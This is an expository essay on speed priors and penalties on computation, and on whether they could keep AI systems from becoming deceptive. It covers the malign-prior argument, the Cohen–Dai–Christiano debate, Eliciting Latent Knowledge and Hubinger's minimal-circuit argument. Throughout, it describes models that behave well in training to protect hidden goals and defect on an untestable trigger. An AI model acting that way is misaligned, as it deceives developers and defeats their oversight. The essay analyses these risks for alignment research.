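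A quantum computer that could break encryption would be a more serious test. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, estimates that such a machine could factor a number of the size commonly used in encryption within a week. Even this would not be conclusive, because the best known classical methods need roughly 2^112 steps for the same number, and a program that computed the universe could use them and stay within the budget. But the program would need extra code to recognise the problem and insert the answer, and that code would have to work for every other problem people gave the machine.

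Even if large quantum computers work, someone who believes in the speed prior can still conclude that ordinary computers can simulate them efficiently. *Is quantum phenomena anthropic evidence for BQP=BPP?* explores this inference with a thought experiment. Before each of its steps, a simulation computes some complicated quantum result by the fastest classical method. If every classical method were slow, the simulation would be slow too, and observers inside it would be improbable under a penalty on running time. Observers who find themselves in the simulation therefore have evidence that a fast method exists. Most complexity theorists would regard this as a reason to doubt the prior, since they think no such method exists.

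### Short laws that take long to run

The main alternative is that physics is simple to state but takes a lot of computation to simulate. The equation for the quantum wave function is short, and Schmidhuber himself calls the wave function "just a short formula" that a very compact algorithm can compute. But all known general methods for solving the equation on an ordinary computer take time that grows exponentially with the number of particles.

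Suppose a 1,000-bit program states the exact laws and needs 2^600 steps to predict some experiments with 600 qubits. A rival program adds a 50-bit rule that makes large quantum states collapse, and needs only 2^400 steps. M gives the exact program 2^50 times the weight of the rival. S_Kt gives the rival 2^150 times the weight of the exact program, and S_Fast gives it 2^100 times the weight. If the exact laws are true, both speed priors initially favour the wrong program.

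The speed priors can recover from this. If the exact laws predict each outcome with certainty and the rival gives it a probability of one half, 150 outcomes cancel the rival's advantage under S_Kt. But the exact program's penalty keeps growing as experiments get larger, because each additional qubit doubles its running time and adds another bit to the penalty. The guarantee of Filan and colleagues may no longer apply to such data, while M's guarantee still does, because the laws remain computable. M's advantage has little practical use, though, because nobody can compute M and an ordinary computer couldn't run the exact program for 2^600 steps.

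Another response keeps the penalty on time but changes the machine from classical to quantum. *Efficient Induction* considers a prior over efficiently computable hypotheses and concludes that this prior is almost certainly false if the hypotheses are classical circuits, because the world is quantum. Quantum circuits avoid the problem. A speed prior on a quantum machine could still represent a universe with limited resources, but it would no longer predict that quantum computers fail.

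The speed prior also has a defence that doesn't assume physics is easy to compute. A predictor has to predict its own observations, and these may follow regularities that are easy to compute even if the underlying physics is not. A litre of air contains more than 10^22 molecules, and nobody could compute all their paths, but a few multiplications give its pressure. Astronomers can use Newton's laws to predict a planet's orbit without tracking its atoms. Where such rules leave some noise, a program can assign probabilities to it, so S_Kt's loss bound still applies.

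This defence seems right for most of what people observe. It fails for records that contain the results of very long computations, such as the output of a large quantum computer. Accepting it also means giving up the argument for Schmidhuber's physical predictions, because a predictor can find regularities in its observations that take little computation even if neutrons decay at random and the universe takes an enormous amount of computation.

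## The case for a running-time penalty as a safeguard

Writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, use "speed prior" for almost any preference for models that compute less. Schmidhuber instead wanted a distribution for predicting data, and he defended it with a claim about the machine that computes the universe. A developer who penalises computation in training doesn't have to accept that claim. She is choosing among models that all do the task, and she hopes that the dangerous ones need more computation than the safe ones.

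The two uses therefore need separate arguments. Proof that neutrons decay at random would refute Schmidhuber's account of physics without affecting the developer's hope. Conversely, Filan and colleagues prove a limit on the number of errors that S_Kt makes, but this does not show that the programs with the most weight are harmless, because a predictor that makes few errors may still make them when they do the most harm.

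The wider usage also covers several quantities. *Musings on the Speed Prior* includes penalties on the size and depth of circuits, which are networks of logic gates. Size is the number of gates, and depth is the longest chain of gates that a signal passes through. A table of 2^30 stored answers needs more than a billion gates, but about 30 layers are enough to pick out one answer, so a size penalty counts heavily against the table while a depth penalty hardly affects it. One reader of the essay called it nonstandard to count circuit size as speed, which is a fair objection because the number of gates is also a kind of description length. It is clearer to call the wider idea a running-time penalty and to keep "speed prior" for distributions with Schmidhuber's two properties.

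### Simulated beings that steer the predictions

One argument for penalising running time builds on alignment researcher Paul Christiano's argument that M gives a lot of weight to programs in which intelligent beings control the output. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* develops his argument with examples.

M includes every program, so it includes programs that simulate a universe with simple laws from its beginning and print whatever happens at one particular place in it. Such a program can be short even if its universe becomes very complicated, and intelligent life may evolve there. The inhabitants might realise that predictors elsewhere use M to make important decisions, and that a short program could be printing what happens at some easily described place in their own universe. By controlling what happens at that place, they could influence those decisions. They would first reproduce the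 data the predictor has already seen, so that their program keeps its weight. Then, when a decision matters to them, they would write the continuation that leads to the result they want.

Such a program can outweigh an honest one because an honest program that simulates our universe must specify both the universe's laws and the location of the predictor's sensor in space and time. The beings in the other program can instead work out which sequences are likely to guide important decisions and concentrate on those. Suppose the honest program needs 500 bits for the laws and 300 for the sensor, for a total of 800. The other program needs 500 bits for its laws and 50 for the place where it reads its output. If the beings devote one part in 2^150 of their efforts to our sequence, that is equivalent to another 150 bits, for a total of 700. M then gives their continuation 2^100 times the weight of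 the honest one.

However, a universe in which life evolves takes a long time to simulate. Suppose it takes 2^400 steps, the rough figure used earlier for our own universe, and suppose an honest program of 800 bits uses shortcuts to predict the sensor in 2^40 steps.

| Program | Effective length in bits | Steps | Weight in M | Weight in S_Kt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated civilisation | 700 | 2^400 | 2^(-700) | 2^(-1100) |
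| Fast honest predictor | 800 | 2^40 | 2^(-800) | 2^(-840) |

S_Kt gives the honest predictor 2^260 times the weight it gives the civilisation. This protection is attractive because nobody has to recognise the hostile programs. The penalty applies to every slow program, and evolution seems to be a very slow way to produce a predictor.

But an honest program that simulates our whole universe would be just as slow as the civilisation. The speed prior helps only if there is a fast honest program that isn't much longer. In this example, if that program has more than 1,060 bits, the speed prior favours the civilisation.

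### Whether the beings could find better algorithms

In 2019 the AI theorist Michael Cohen posted a design for a safe AI system online for comment. The design relied on a prior that penalised computation steps. The cryptographer Wei Dai objected that beings inside a hypothesis could predict better than the prior's ordering of programs would suggest.

A speed prior still favours short programs, but beings inside such a program who want to predict our world have no reason to favour short algorithms. They can study our world's physics, chemistry and biology and then use the best algorithm they can find, however long it is. Since they invent the algorithm while the program runs, it adds nothing to the program's length. A fast method of predicting a human being might take very many bits to write down, far more than it takes to describe a simple world in which somebody has a reason to invent that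 method.

Dai compared this to a robot stranded on a planet without technology. The shortest program that gets the robot to another star is probably a general intelligence with some goal that requires space travel. A program that specified every invention needed would be much longer.

Christiano, who took Dai's side, argued that if the laws of physics take n bits and a good fast approximation takes N bits, where N is much larger, the direct hypothesis needs N bits. The civilisation hypothesis needs only about n, because the beings work out the approximation themselves. Suppose the fast honest predictor in the table needs 10,000 bits instead of 800. Its weight under S_Kt is then 2^(-10,040), and the civilisation outweighs it by a factor of 2^8940. The honest predictor would have the greater weight only if the civilisation had to run for more than 2^9340 steps.

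Cohen replied that whatever prediction algorithm the beings use could also run on its own, and would then take less computation than a program in which the beings run it while watching for the right moment to betray the predictor. Dai answered that the slower program may still be shorter, as his objection requires. Cohen doubted that it would be shorter, because the powerful algorithms that people have found useful tend to have short descriptions, and he expected the beings to discover something similar. If 900 bits are enough for a good fast predictor, S_Kt again favours honesty in the example. The comparison depends mostly on how long such a predictor has to be, which neither of them could show.

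Cohen also denied that the beings could avoid a preference for short algorithms. There are infinitely many algorithms, so anyone who assigns probabilities to them must favour those that come early in some order. He regarded the beings' ordering as just a speed prior updated on the evidence. Scientists use heuristics to approximate a search that the prior does in full.

Christiano thought this missed what reasoning adds. An engineer who knows the laws of a system can judge how closely an approximation follows them without first testing it on data. Updating a speed prior on past data does not do this, except through programs in the prior that reason the same way. Cohen pointed out that a program that does science is shorter than one that does science and then betrays the predictor. But a program that does science to predict well is already a reasoner with a goal, and Christiano worries that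 its goal may be something other than good prediction. Christiano's argument seems stronger here, because if the prior's best predictors are reasoners, a penalty on slow evolution doesn't establish what their goals are.

They also disagreed about overhead. Cohen argued that a system able to run any algorithm will run each one more slowly than a machine built for it. He was 97 per cent confident of at least a twofold slowdown, and 75 per cent confident that evolved life would cause an enormous one. Christiano replied that the program might give the beings a way to run their code directly on the underlying machine without losing speed. Dai noted that some machines do not allow this, but that the program could have the most important routines built in. Cohen answered that every built-in routine makes the program longer. With everything built in, the program would be a predictor plus the code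 for betrayal, which is longer than the predictor alone.

A twofold slowdown matters very little under S_Kt, where the penalty is one bit. Cohen's prior penalized running time far more heavily, multiplying a model's weight by a number β, less than 1, for each step the model could use in an episode (one round of interaction with the system). With β at 0.999, going from one million to two million steps adds a penalty of more than 1,400 bits. At that rate the overhead would be decisive, but accurate models of the world would be penalized too. Christiano estimated that the weight of a model needing 10^15 steps would fall by a factor of about e^(10^12).

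He also found a loophole in Cohen's first version, which did not count the time spent constructing a model. A program could therefore avoid the penalty by computing its answers during construction. Cohen conceded the point. He put the chance that beings of this kind would dominate the predictions at about one in five, which he considered very high for a safety problem.

Dai then asked whether any value of β would make the system both safe and useful. If the penalty is extremely harsh, the favoured program just copies random bits. As the penalty weakens, the models improve, and at some point the beings may take over. Nobody can find that point safely by trial and error. Cohen suggested starting with a harsh penalty and relaxing it gradually until the system reaches human-level performance. This works only if the system becomes useful before it becomes dangerous, and Dai knew of no argument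 that it would. Christiano thought the only good arguments applied when running time counts for nearly everything and program length for very little.

### From running time to memory

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, penalise memory instead of running time in the published version of their design. The system works in a sealed room with a human operator and tries to maximise its reward for the current episode only. Opening the door ends the episode, so anything the system causes outside comes too late to change that reward. The system should therefore have no reason to seek power there.

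But the system has to learn this, and past data may not settle it. One model of the world might predict the reward the operator gives, while another might predict the number stored in the computer's memory, which somebody could alter after leaving the room. If nobody has ever altered it, the two models have made identical predictions, but the second gives the system a reason to influence people outside the room.

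To favour the first model, Cohen and colleagues multiply each model's weight by β for every memory cell it may use during an episode. A model that follows events outside the room as well as inside it should need more cells. If β is 1/2, needing 1,000 extra cells divides a model's weight by 2^1000. They prove that the probability that the system eventually uses only harmless models tends to 1 as β tends to zero.

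The proof assumes that every harmful model that predicts accurately enough needs more memory during an episode than a perfectly accurate model does. As evidence, the paper reports that among agents with above-median scores on a public leaderboard of learning tasks, memory use increased with the size of the environment. This supports the general idea that modelling a larger system takes more memory, but it doesn't test models that have a reason to hide anything. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) also bases its safety proof on an assumption about memory.

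The change does not directly address Dai's objection. A model can use any amount of time and memory between episodes without penalty, so a program could simulate a whole civilisation then. The theorem excludes a harmful program of this kind only if the assumption about memory holds for that program.

### The extra work of deceiving

Another argument for the penalty concerns neural networks. Training adjusts the numbers inside a network until it performs well. Many settings of these numbers may perform equally well, and training's tendency to reach some rather than others acts as a prior. Alignment researchers worry that training may produce a deceptive model, which behaves well because good behaviour serves some other goal for now. For example, the model may expect training to change its goal if it misbehaves.

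During training, an aligned model and a deceptive model both have to do the task, but the aligned model does it directly. According to *Musings on the Speed Prior*, deceptive planning is "one step removed" from this, because the deceptive model must first work out that doing the task serves its real goal. If the developers ask both models to sort a list, the deceptive model has to consider whether it is in training, what the developers want, and what would happen if it refused, before sorting the list in the same way as the aligned model.

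This argument is strong because the deceptive model's extra work brings no advantage in training. An aligned model can use any method that the deceptive model uses for the task and skip the extra work. If selection favours less computation and nothing else differs, the aligned model should always be selected, however clever the deceptive one is.

The essay's first reply is that any workable penalty must also take account of length, and the aligned model may need a longer description. How much longer it can be and still be preferred depends on how the penalty is set. If the task takes 2^30 steps and the deceptive model's thoughts about training add 2^20, that model is about 0.1 per cent slower. S_Kt penalises this extra time by around 0.0014 bits, so the deceptive model is preferred if its description is even one bit shorter. A logarithmic penalty has a real effect only if deceiving takes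 about as much computation as the task itself, or more.

Memory further reduces the computation needed, because a model that can store its conclusions has to work out only once that it should behave well. If it spends 2^20 steps on this and then handles 2^20 tasks, the average is one step per task, plus the time to look up the conclusion. Another objection in the essay is that a fast model may carry out an inner search that has no preference for fast programs.

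### Looking up an answer or imitating a person

Paul Christiano, Mark Xu and Ajeya Cotra discuss a related use of the penalty in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. A second component, called the reporter, answers people's questions about the vault, such as whether the diamond is still there. The developers train the reporter on questions whose answers they can check.

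Two different reporters could do equally well on those cases. A direct translator looks up the answer in the predictor's internal model of the vault and puts it into human terms. A human imitator predicts what a person would conclude from the camera footage. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera, and the predictor's model includes the theft. The translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the imitator reports that it is there. The imitator's answer is as misleading as a deceptive model's, although the imitator needs no hidden goal and so is not deceptive in the strict sense.

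*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* suggests that a penalty on computation could favour the translator. It represents a person's understanding of the world as a Bayes net, a network of possible facts with probabilities for how each depends on others. A reporter that imitates a person has to calculate what the whole network implies to answer even one question. The translator may only have to look up one result, because the predictor has already done its own calculation. The report says this approach "offers much more hope" than its earlier ideas, as quoted in *Musings on the Speed Prior*, but leaves it for further research.

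The imitator may still need less computation, depending on what the penalty measures. Suppose a person's network has a million facts and the predictor's has a billion. At one step per fact, the imitator takes a million steps to answer a question. A translator that goes straight to the relevant facts might take a thousand steps, but one that has to work through the predictor's whole network takes a billion. As the predictor becomes more capable, its network grows relative to the person's, which seems to favour the imitator in the limit of very capable systems.

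"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" answers that neither reporter can do its calculations perfectly with finite computation, so both make mistakes, and more computation reduces them. The translator can use calculations the predictor has already done, so it should get more answers right for the same additional effort. This gives the translator a clear advantage if the penalty counts only the additional effort. But if the penalty also counts the predictor's work, say 10^12 steps, then saving a million steps changes the total by only one part in a million.

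*Musings on the Speed Prior* calls the argument "very fragile". The argument requires training questions that people can answer but the imitator sometimes gets wrong. If the training questions are easy enough, the imitator gets all of them right, and reusing earlier work gives the translator no advantage in accuracy. The translator also has to offer a better trade-off between accuracy and running time than every other possible reporter, not just the imitator.

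The most serious difficulty is again length. A very strong penalty on time alone favours a table of memorised answers, so length has to count too. But translating between an alien model of the world and human concepts may require a very long program. In the example, the translator that knows where to look is a thousand times faster than the imitator. Under S_Kt, that speed offsets only about 10 bits of extra length, so if the translator is longer than that, S_Kt gives the imitator more weight. A harsher penalty on time would offset more bits. But in the worst case, which the report was meant to address, the translator could be longer by any amount, so no fixed penalty is guaranteed to be enough.

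### Three models compared on length and time

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* addresses the problem of length. It assumes that training favours short, fast programs, and it compares three models that all search for and choose the action that best serves their goal.

The aligned model stores a goal close to the one that the developers reward. The simple deceptive model stores only the simplest possible goal. In every episode it has to infer that it is in training, that behaving well will help it later, and what the developers want. The fast deceptive model stores both goals and a test for which one to follow. For instance, it might behave well until its input contains the factors of a certain 2,048-bit number, which nobody can compute and which therefore cannot appear in training.

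Suppose the search procedure takes 10,000 bits to specify, the developers' goal 200, the simplest goal 20 and the test 50. Searching for a good action takes 2^30 steps, working out the developers' goal takes 2^36, and running the test takes 2^10.

| Model | Length in bits | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 10,200 | 2^30 |
| Simple deceptive | 10,020 | 2^30 + 2^36 |
| Fast deceptive | 10,270 | 2^30 + 2^10 |

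The fast deceptive model is both longer and slower than the aligned one, so it scores worse under any weighting of length against time. The simple deceptive model is 180 bits shorter than the aligned one but takes 65 times as long, so which of the two scores better depends on how many bits the penalty adds for the extra steps.

The essay argues that storing a useful fact usually takes fewer resources than deriving it again, because a search has to consider several wrong candidates before it finds the right one. Its example is chess programs, which have improved for years on fixed hardware because people found better heuristics. Matching a few years of such improvements through faster hardware alone takes an exponential increase in computing power. This suggests that a modest amount of stored knowledge can replace a great deal of search. The essay does not estimate how much search it can replace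 in neural networks, but calls for others to do so.

The actual speed priors penalise running time too weakly for this argument to work. Under S_Kt, running 65 times as long adds a penalty of only about 6 bits, so the simple deceptive model has about 2^174 times the weight of the aligned one. S_Fast penalises length twice, so it favours the deceptive model even more. The aligned model would have more weight under S_Kt only if working out the developers' goal made the deceptive model more than 2^180 times slower. The outcome is different if the penalty grows in proportion to the number of steps. At one bit per 2^27 steps, the deceptive model's extra 2^36 steps add a penalty of 512 bits, which gives the aligned model far more weight.

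In the essay's practical proposal, developers avoid choosing a rate by starting with a small allowance of computation per action and increasing it gradually until the model performs well. A limit of 2^31 steps leaves enough time for the aligned model but not for the simple deceptive one. The fast deceptive model also fits within the limit, but it is longer than the aligned model. The method amounts to choosing the shortest program that runs within a time limit, as with the measure K^t of Lu and Oliveira. The increases may have to be small, because if working out the goal took only 2^20 steps, the limit would have to be within about 0.1 per cent of what the aligned model needs.

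*Musings on the Speed Prior* suggests circuit size as another way to avoid choosing a rate. A circuit has no loops, so a calculation of 2^36 steps needs about 2^36 gates if each step needs its own gate. Storing another 180 bits of a goal needs only a few hundred gates. On these figures, the smallest circuit would store the goal rather than run the calculation. But the essay finds no clear reason why circuit size should strike the right balance between length and computation, though it also finds no strong reason why it should not.

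### Where the model keeps its goal

The comparison assumes that a goal is a separate part of a program, since all three models use the same search procedure and differ only in the goal they give it. A reader of *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* objected that nobody knows how to train a network that has a general ability to reason and a replaceable goal. The reader also thought the division was circular, because the shared search procedure already has aims of its own.

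The essay's author replied that mixing the goal with the search procedure strengthens the argument. Suppose that a network guards the diamond through thousands of habits, such as checking the door and following anyone who approaches. A deceptive model needs all the same habits to perform well in training, plus something more for its hidden goal. It saves no length by leaving out the developers' goal, because that goal was never a separate part of the network. This reply is reasonable for models that run mostly on habits, but less convincing for a model that learns to plan in unfamiliar situations, where one general procedure could replace many of the habits.

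Another reader argued that working out what the developers want may take almost no extra time, because a capable model has to understand its surroundings anyway, and that understanding already includes what people reward. The time advantage of the aligned model would then shrink as models improve. The author answered that an aligned model could make the same saving. Instead of storing the developers' goal in detail, it could store the instruction to find out what they want and do it. The deceptive model needs that instruction too, plus a further goal that gives it a reason to follow the instruction. The reader replied that a simple goal such as gaining knowledge might still be shorter than an instruction that refers to other people's wishes. Which is shorter depends on the concepts a network already has for other purposes, and neither side had evidence about that.

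Even if the argument succeeds, it covers only some of the ways a model can go wrong. A model trained to keep a diamond safe may learn that its developers judge it by what the cameras show, and then fool the cameras when it gets the chance. This model has no second goal to hide and needs no extra reasoning about training, so the penalty gives no advantage to a model that really protects the diamond. The essay's author agreed that the argument does not apply to this case. The comparison also counts a model as "aligned" if its goal fits the training tasks, even though that goal may lead to bad behaviour elsewhere.

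Memory that lasts from one episode to the next also weakens the argument, because the simple deceptive model can then work out the developers' goal once and store it. The author therefore recommends that developers avoid it. One reader suggested limiting the computation for each chess move or predicted word instead of for each episode. This could stop a model from doing all the reasoning at once, but a model with lasting memory could still spread the work over many moves.

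The argument also compares finished models, whereas training changes one model step by step. A network might acquire a wrong goal early on, before it understands that it is in training. Once it understands, it may behave well to protect that goal. A shorter and faster aligned model may exist, but training might never reach it from there. The author thinks this kind of deception is possible even with a well-chosen penalty. But the penalty would turn the problem into one of giving the network the right goal while it still knows too little to deceive anyone, which the author expects to be much easier.

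## Fast programs that search for slow ones

The main theoretical objection to relying on a penalty for total running time is that a program can build or choose another model while it runs, and let that model produce the answer. The penalty then falls mostly on the search and hardly at all on the model it finds, which may be slow and deceptive. The argument that deception takes extra computation does not cover this case, because it compares models that are already complete.

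### Whether a minimal circuit can contain an agent

In *Open question* (2018), Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can be a "daemon", a system that pursues its own goals and solves the problem only because that currently helps it. He blamed M's unlimited computing time for the weight M gives such systems, and suspected that the fastest solution to a problem never involves one.

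Christiano's reason is that deception takes extra gates. If a circuit uses a million gates to predict the weather and another 50,000 to work out whether predicting well serves its goals, replacing those 50,000 with a fixed "yes" gives a smaller circuit that makes the same predictions. He adds that the daemon has to do the prediction itself somewhere, so it should contain a smaller circuit that does only that.

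The two kinds of work may be hard to separate in a real circuit. Christiano's extreme case is a cryptographically scrambled daemon, for which no efficient procedure can turn the circuit into a smaller one that still works. A proof only needs to show that the smaller circuit exists, but the natural way to show this is to construct it.

Even a proof that minimal circuits are safe might not apply to the circuits that training finds. An efficient method that found the smallest circuit for every function could distinguish pseudorandom functions from truly random ones, because only the pseudorandom functions have small circuits. If one-way functions exist, no efficient method can do this, so training cannot always find the minimal circuit. Developers would also need to know that slightly larger circuits are safe, and the daemon in the example is only 5 per cent larger than the minimum.

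The question also needs some restrictions. If the task is to predict a scheming opponent, the smallest circuit may have to reproduce the opponent's schemes, which is little evidence about the penalty. More troublingly, a minimal circuit might pursue useful subgoals directly, and keep pursuing them where they do harm. Evolution similarly gave people a taste for food and friendship rather than a wish to have as many descendants as possible, perhaps because working backwards from that wish takes too much thought. Christiano's argument removes only reasoning that leads from a hidden goal to the task. Pursuing a subgoal directly saves computation when it serves the task, so the penalty may favour it.

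### Storing an answer or searching for it

In a related argument, *exorcizing the speed prior* (2018) considers a penalty equal to a program's length plus the logarithm of its running time, as under S_Kt. Suppose the solution to a problem is a string of 100 bits. Storing it in the program adds 100 bits to the penalty. A program that instead tries every such string may need 2^100 trials, which also adds about 100 bits. It also needs code to generate and test the candidates, so searching does not reduce the penalty.

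The argument extends to more intelligent searches, assuming that k bits of built-in knowledge shorten a search by at most a factor of 2^k. Those k bits also lengthen the program, which lowers its weight by a factor of 2^k, so the faster search can at most make up for the added length. A program that searches intelligently therefore has no more weight than one that already contains what the search would find.

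The result depends on how the prior trades length against time. S_Fast penalises length twice, so storing the 100-bit answer adds 200 bits to the penalty, while running 2^100 trials still adds 100. If each test takes 2^20 steps, the search gets more weight than the stored answer as long as its code adds fewer than 40 bits of length. Penalising the number of gates favours storing the answer, because that penalty grows with the number of trials rather than its logarithm. A circuit with separate gates for each trial would need more than 2^100 of them, while about 100 would be enough to store the answer.

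A reader objected that the assumption fails even for systems of linear equations. With 10,000 unknown bits, there are 2^10,000 candidate solutions, but Gaussian elimination, which removes one unknown at a time, takes only about 10^12 steps. A program for it might be 1,000 bits long, however many unknowns there are. Its penalty under S_Kt would be roughly 1,040 bits, compared with 10,000 for a program that stores the solution. The reader thought the assumption more plausible for problems that no method solves much faster than brute force. But if intelligence were like that, every intelligent agent would need an enormous description, which the reader doubted.

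This objection seems decisive against the general claim. The essay itself calls the argument "very fake" and grants that some problems may be complex enough to make a learner acquire general reasoning. Short, clever methods make it worthwhile to work out an answer at run time.

### Hubinger's construction

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) that the answer to Christiano's question is probably yes. He begins with tasks that require learning. Each input contains some labelled pictures and one unlabelled picture, which the circuit has to label by following the examples. One input might show birds and aeroplanes, and the next might show healthy and diseased leaves.

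A circuit that stores a separate classifier for each problem grows with the number of problems. A circuit that learns from the examples can use the same gates every time. If each stored classifier takes a million gates and the learning circuit takes a trillion, the learning circuit is smaller once there are more than a million problems. Hubinger's first premise is that for some natural set of tasks, the minimal circuit searches for a model at run time and then uses it.

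He also relies on the claim that the fastest search does not return the fastest model. A search that tests n candidates takes about

n × (m + f + l) + f* steps.

Here m is the time to generate a candidate, f the time to run it on the examples, l the time to score the result, and f* the time to run the chosen model on the actual question. Suppose the search tests a million candidates at 10,000 steps each, about 10^10 steps in total, and the model it chooses runs in 1,000 steps. Finding a model that runs in 10 steps would save 990 steps, about one ten-millionth of the total, but testing one more candidate takes 10,000 steps, so the fastest search stops at the first model that works.

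The search may well stop at a simple model, because simple programs are easy to reach in most orderings. Hubinger adds that if real data mostly follow simple rules, a successful search has to favour simple models to some extent. But a preference for simplicity can favour a deceptive model, because its goal may have a very short description. His remaining premise is that the search returns a deceptive model on at least one task in the set.

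From there Hubinger constructs a single task whose minimal circuit is deceptive. He represents each task as a Markov decision process, which has states, actions, probabilities for the first state and for each later one, and a reward for every action. A policy specifies an action for each state, and its value is its expected total reward. He counts a policy as deceptive if it behaves deceptively in at least one state.

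Let there be N tasks, and let π be the smallest circuit whose average value over them is at least B. The new task T* picks one of the N tasks, each with probability 1/N, and then proceeds exactly as that task would. Its states are the states of all N tasks put together, so the circuit can tell which task it faces. For any policy,

value on T* = (1/N) × the sum of its values on the N tasks.

A circuit therefore reaches B on T* exactly when its average over the original tasks reaches B, so π is again the smallest circuit that qualifies. In some state of one of the original tasks, π behaves deceptively. That state also belongs to T*, so the minimal circuit for T* is deceptive.

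| Step in the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| For some set of tasks, the minimal circuit searches for a model at run time | Assumed |
| The fastest search need not return the fastest model | Supported by the costs of searching |
| On one of those tasks, the search returns a deceptive model | Assumed |
| Some single task then has a deceptive minimal circuit | Proved |

One reader noticed that the proved step uses no facts about deception, so "deceptive" could be replaced by any other property, such as printing the letter q. The step doesn't depend on the search either, and it still works if we replace the number of gates with program length or running time. The converse is trivial because a single task is a set with one member, so Hubinger has shown that the question about sets of tasks is mathematically equivalent to the question about single tasks.

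He agreed that the result is more general than his use of it, but replied that the story about search makes the premises believable. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* does not "fully buy the proof". The proved step is little more than an average, so any serious doubt has to be about the premises, and Hubinger does not give a concrete set of tasks that satisfies them.

Hubinger's conclusion is also weaker than it may sound, because his definition counts a circuit as deceptive even if it is honest on 999,999 tasks and deceptive on one. The argument is therefore only against a guarantee that minimal circuits are never deceptive, and it gives no estimate of how often they would misbehave. Hubinger allows that penalising computation might still be part of a solution. He also notes that the minimal circuit itself is, in a sense, solving each problem as well as it can, and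 that the danger comes from the model it finds.

Hubinger doubts that developers could avoid the problem just by never setting tasks that require learning. He cites research on how learning can arise spontaneously when a system with limited capacity predicts varied data. A reader pointed out that the proof in that research is about how data from one source can be equivalent to data from many, not about search inside the trained system. Hubinger agreed, but replied that a system that has acquired a learning algorithm has acquired a kind of search.

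### Whether stored answers would beat learning

Critics of the first premise point out that people train models because they cannot write a good image classifier by hand. This limit does not apply to the minimal circuit, which is the smallest circuit that exists, whether or not anybody could find it. If a search would return a certain classifier, a circuit could contain that classifier from the start. Selection for speed should then remove the search for the same reason that it removes deceptive reasoning. A circuit for several tasks could identify the task and then run the policy built in for it.

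Storing a policy can also take less space than it seems. In a maze with a million squares and an exit 2,000 moves from the start, a deterministic program needs to store only the 2,000 moves, since it will never visit most squares. Chance events make this harder, because 20 events with two outcomes each produce about a million histories to prepare for.

Hubinger replies with the example of finding the lowest point of an arbitrary convex function, one whose graph curves upwards like a bowl. There are infinitely many such functions, so no table can hold all the answers. He would be surprised if anything were faster than a method like gradient descent, which repeatedly moves downhill. Even for a large finite set of functions, looking up the answer could be slow.

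The simplest convex functions have the form ax² + bx + c. If a and b are 20-bit numbers, a table of the lowest points needs about 2^40 entries, or a trillion, but the lowest point is always at -b/(2a), which takes a few operations to compute. This formula does better than both the table and gradient descent. The critic expected the best program in general to be something similar, a collection of good heuristics that solve the problem directly.

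For many convex functions no such formula exists, and Hubinger is probably right that a step-by-step search is faster. But gradient descent on a convex function searches among points, which cannot have goals. His argument depends on there being tasks for which the fastest method searches among models capable enough to deceive. Image problems with new examples each time are better evidence that such tasks exist than convex functions, though nobody has shown that the fastest method for them is a general search.

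A later dispute was about how program length and running time grow. A plain table of N answers has a length proportional to N, and the time to find an entry grows like log N. One argument was that a learner's description grows much more slowly than the table, with a similar running time in the limit, so a prior that counts both length and time would eventually prefer the learner.

One reader objected that a hash table takes the same time however many entries it has, because it computes an entry's address directly from the question. The reply was that the time still grows, though very slowly, because a 30-bit hash can distinguish only about a billion entries and a trillion entries need 40 bits. In any case, every method has to read the question and write the answer. These points give the learner no advantage in speed, but it still has the advantage of being a shorter program.

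A compressed table might remove that advantage too, since regularities among the answers could let the table grow as slowly as the learner. Another reader answered with an example from chess. Databases that list the best move in every position with few pieces take up petabytes, and ordinary compression software does little to shrink them, but a program that can recompute them takes up only kilobytes. A prior that weighs both length and running time might favour a program that stores a few megabytes of answers for common endgames and works out the rest with a general method. For many different board games, it might favour a program that adapts a template to each game.

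The chess example supports this reader's suggestion that a good enough compression scheme is itself an inner algorithm, but not Hubinger's premise about deception. The program that recomputes the endgames works backwards from checkmate through every position, and nothing in that procedure would lead it to deceive anyone. In general, the hybrid of stored answers and computation seems the most likely winner, but it's unclear how much of the computation would be a search over models.

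### Small circuits and fast programs

Part of this disagreement comes from treating a minimal circuit as the fastest program. Every gate in a circuit counts towards its size, whatever the input, but a program can contain a huge table and still run fast if it reads only one entry.

For example, suppose there are 2^30 problems, each with an answer of 2^10 bits, so storing all the answers takes 2^40 bits. A learner has 10,000 bits and takes 2^35 steps per problem, and the equivalent circuit has 2^35 gates.

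| Measure | Stored answers | Learner | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps, if the machine can jump to any entry | About 2^10 | 2^35 | Stored answers |
| Gates | About 2^40 | 2^35 | Learner |
| S_Kt penalty in bits | About 2^40 | About 10,035 | Learner |

With only 2^20 problems, the stored answers would need about 2^30 gates, and the smallest circuit would store them. S_Kt would still favor the learner by a wide margin. The first premise is therefore most plausible when the problems are many and varied and the measure counts length in some form. If the measure penalizes only running time, a table scores best and there is no inner search to worry about, but the table can't solve problems it doesn't contain.

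Two other measures allow deception even without an inner search. If a penalty counts only the longest running time over all inputs, and the hardest input needs 2^30 steps, a program can spend a billion steps scheming on an easy input without increasing the penalty. Counting the average running time avoids this problem. A penalty on circuit depth has the same weakness as one on the longest running time, because once one difficult task has set the depth, the circuits for easier tasks can be much deeper than they need to be.

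### Attempts at forwarding

Hubinger's argument works because penalizing the outer program doesn't make its inner search apply the same penalty. He left open the problem of finding a measure that does. Ideally, the prior would be a fixed point, meaning that the best search under it uses the same prior to select a model. The preference would then carry through every level of search.

Training can adjust every part of a network, including the inner search, so it could do this by itself, but the pressure to do so is very weak. In the earlier example, a model that runs 100 times faster reduces the total by only one ten-millionth, and examining more candidates to find such a model would take far more computation than it saves.

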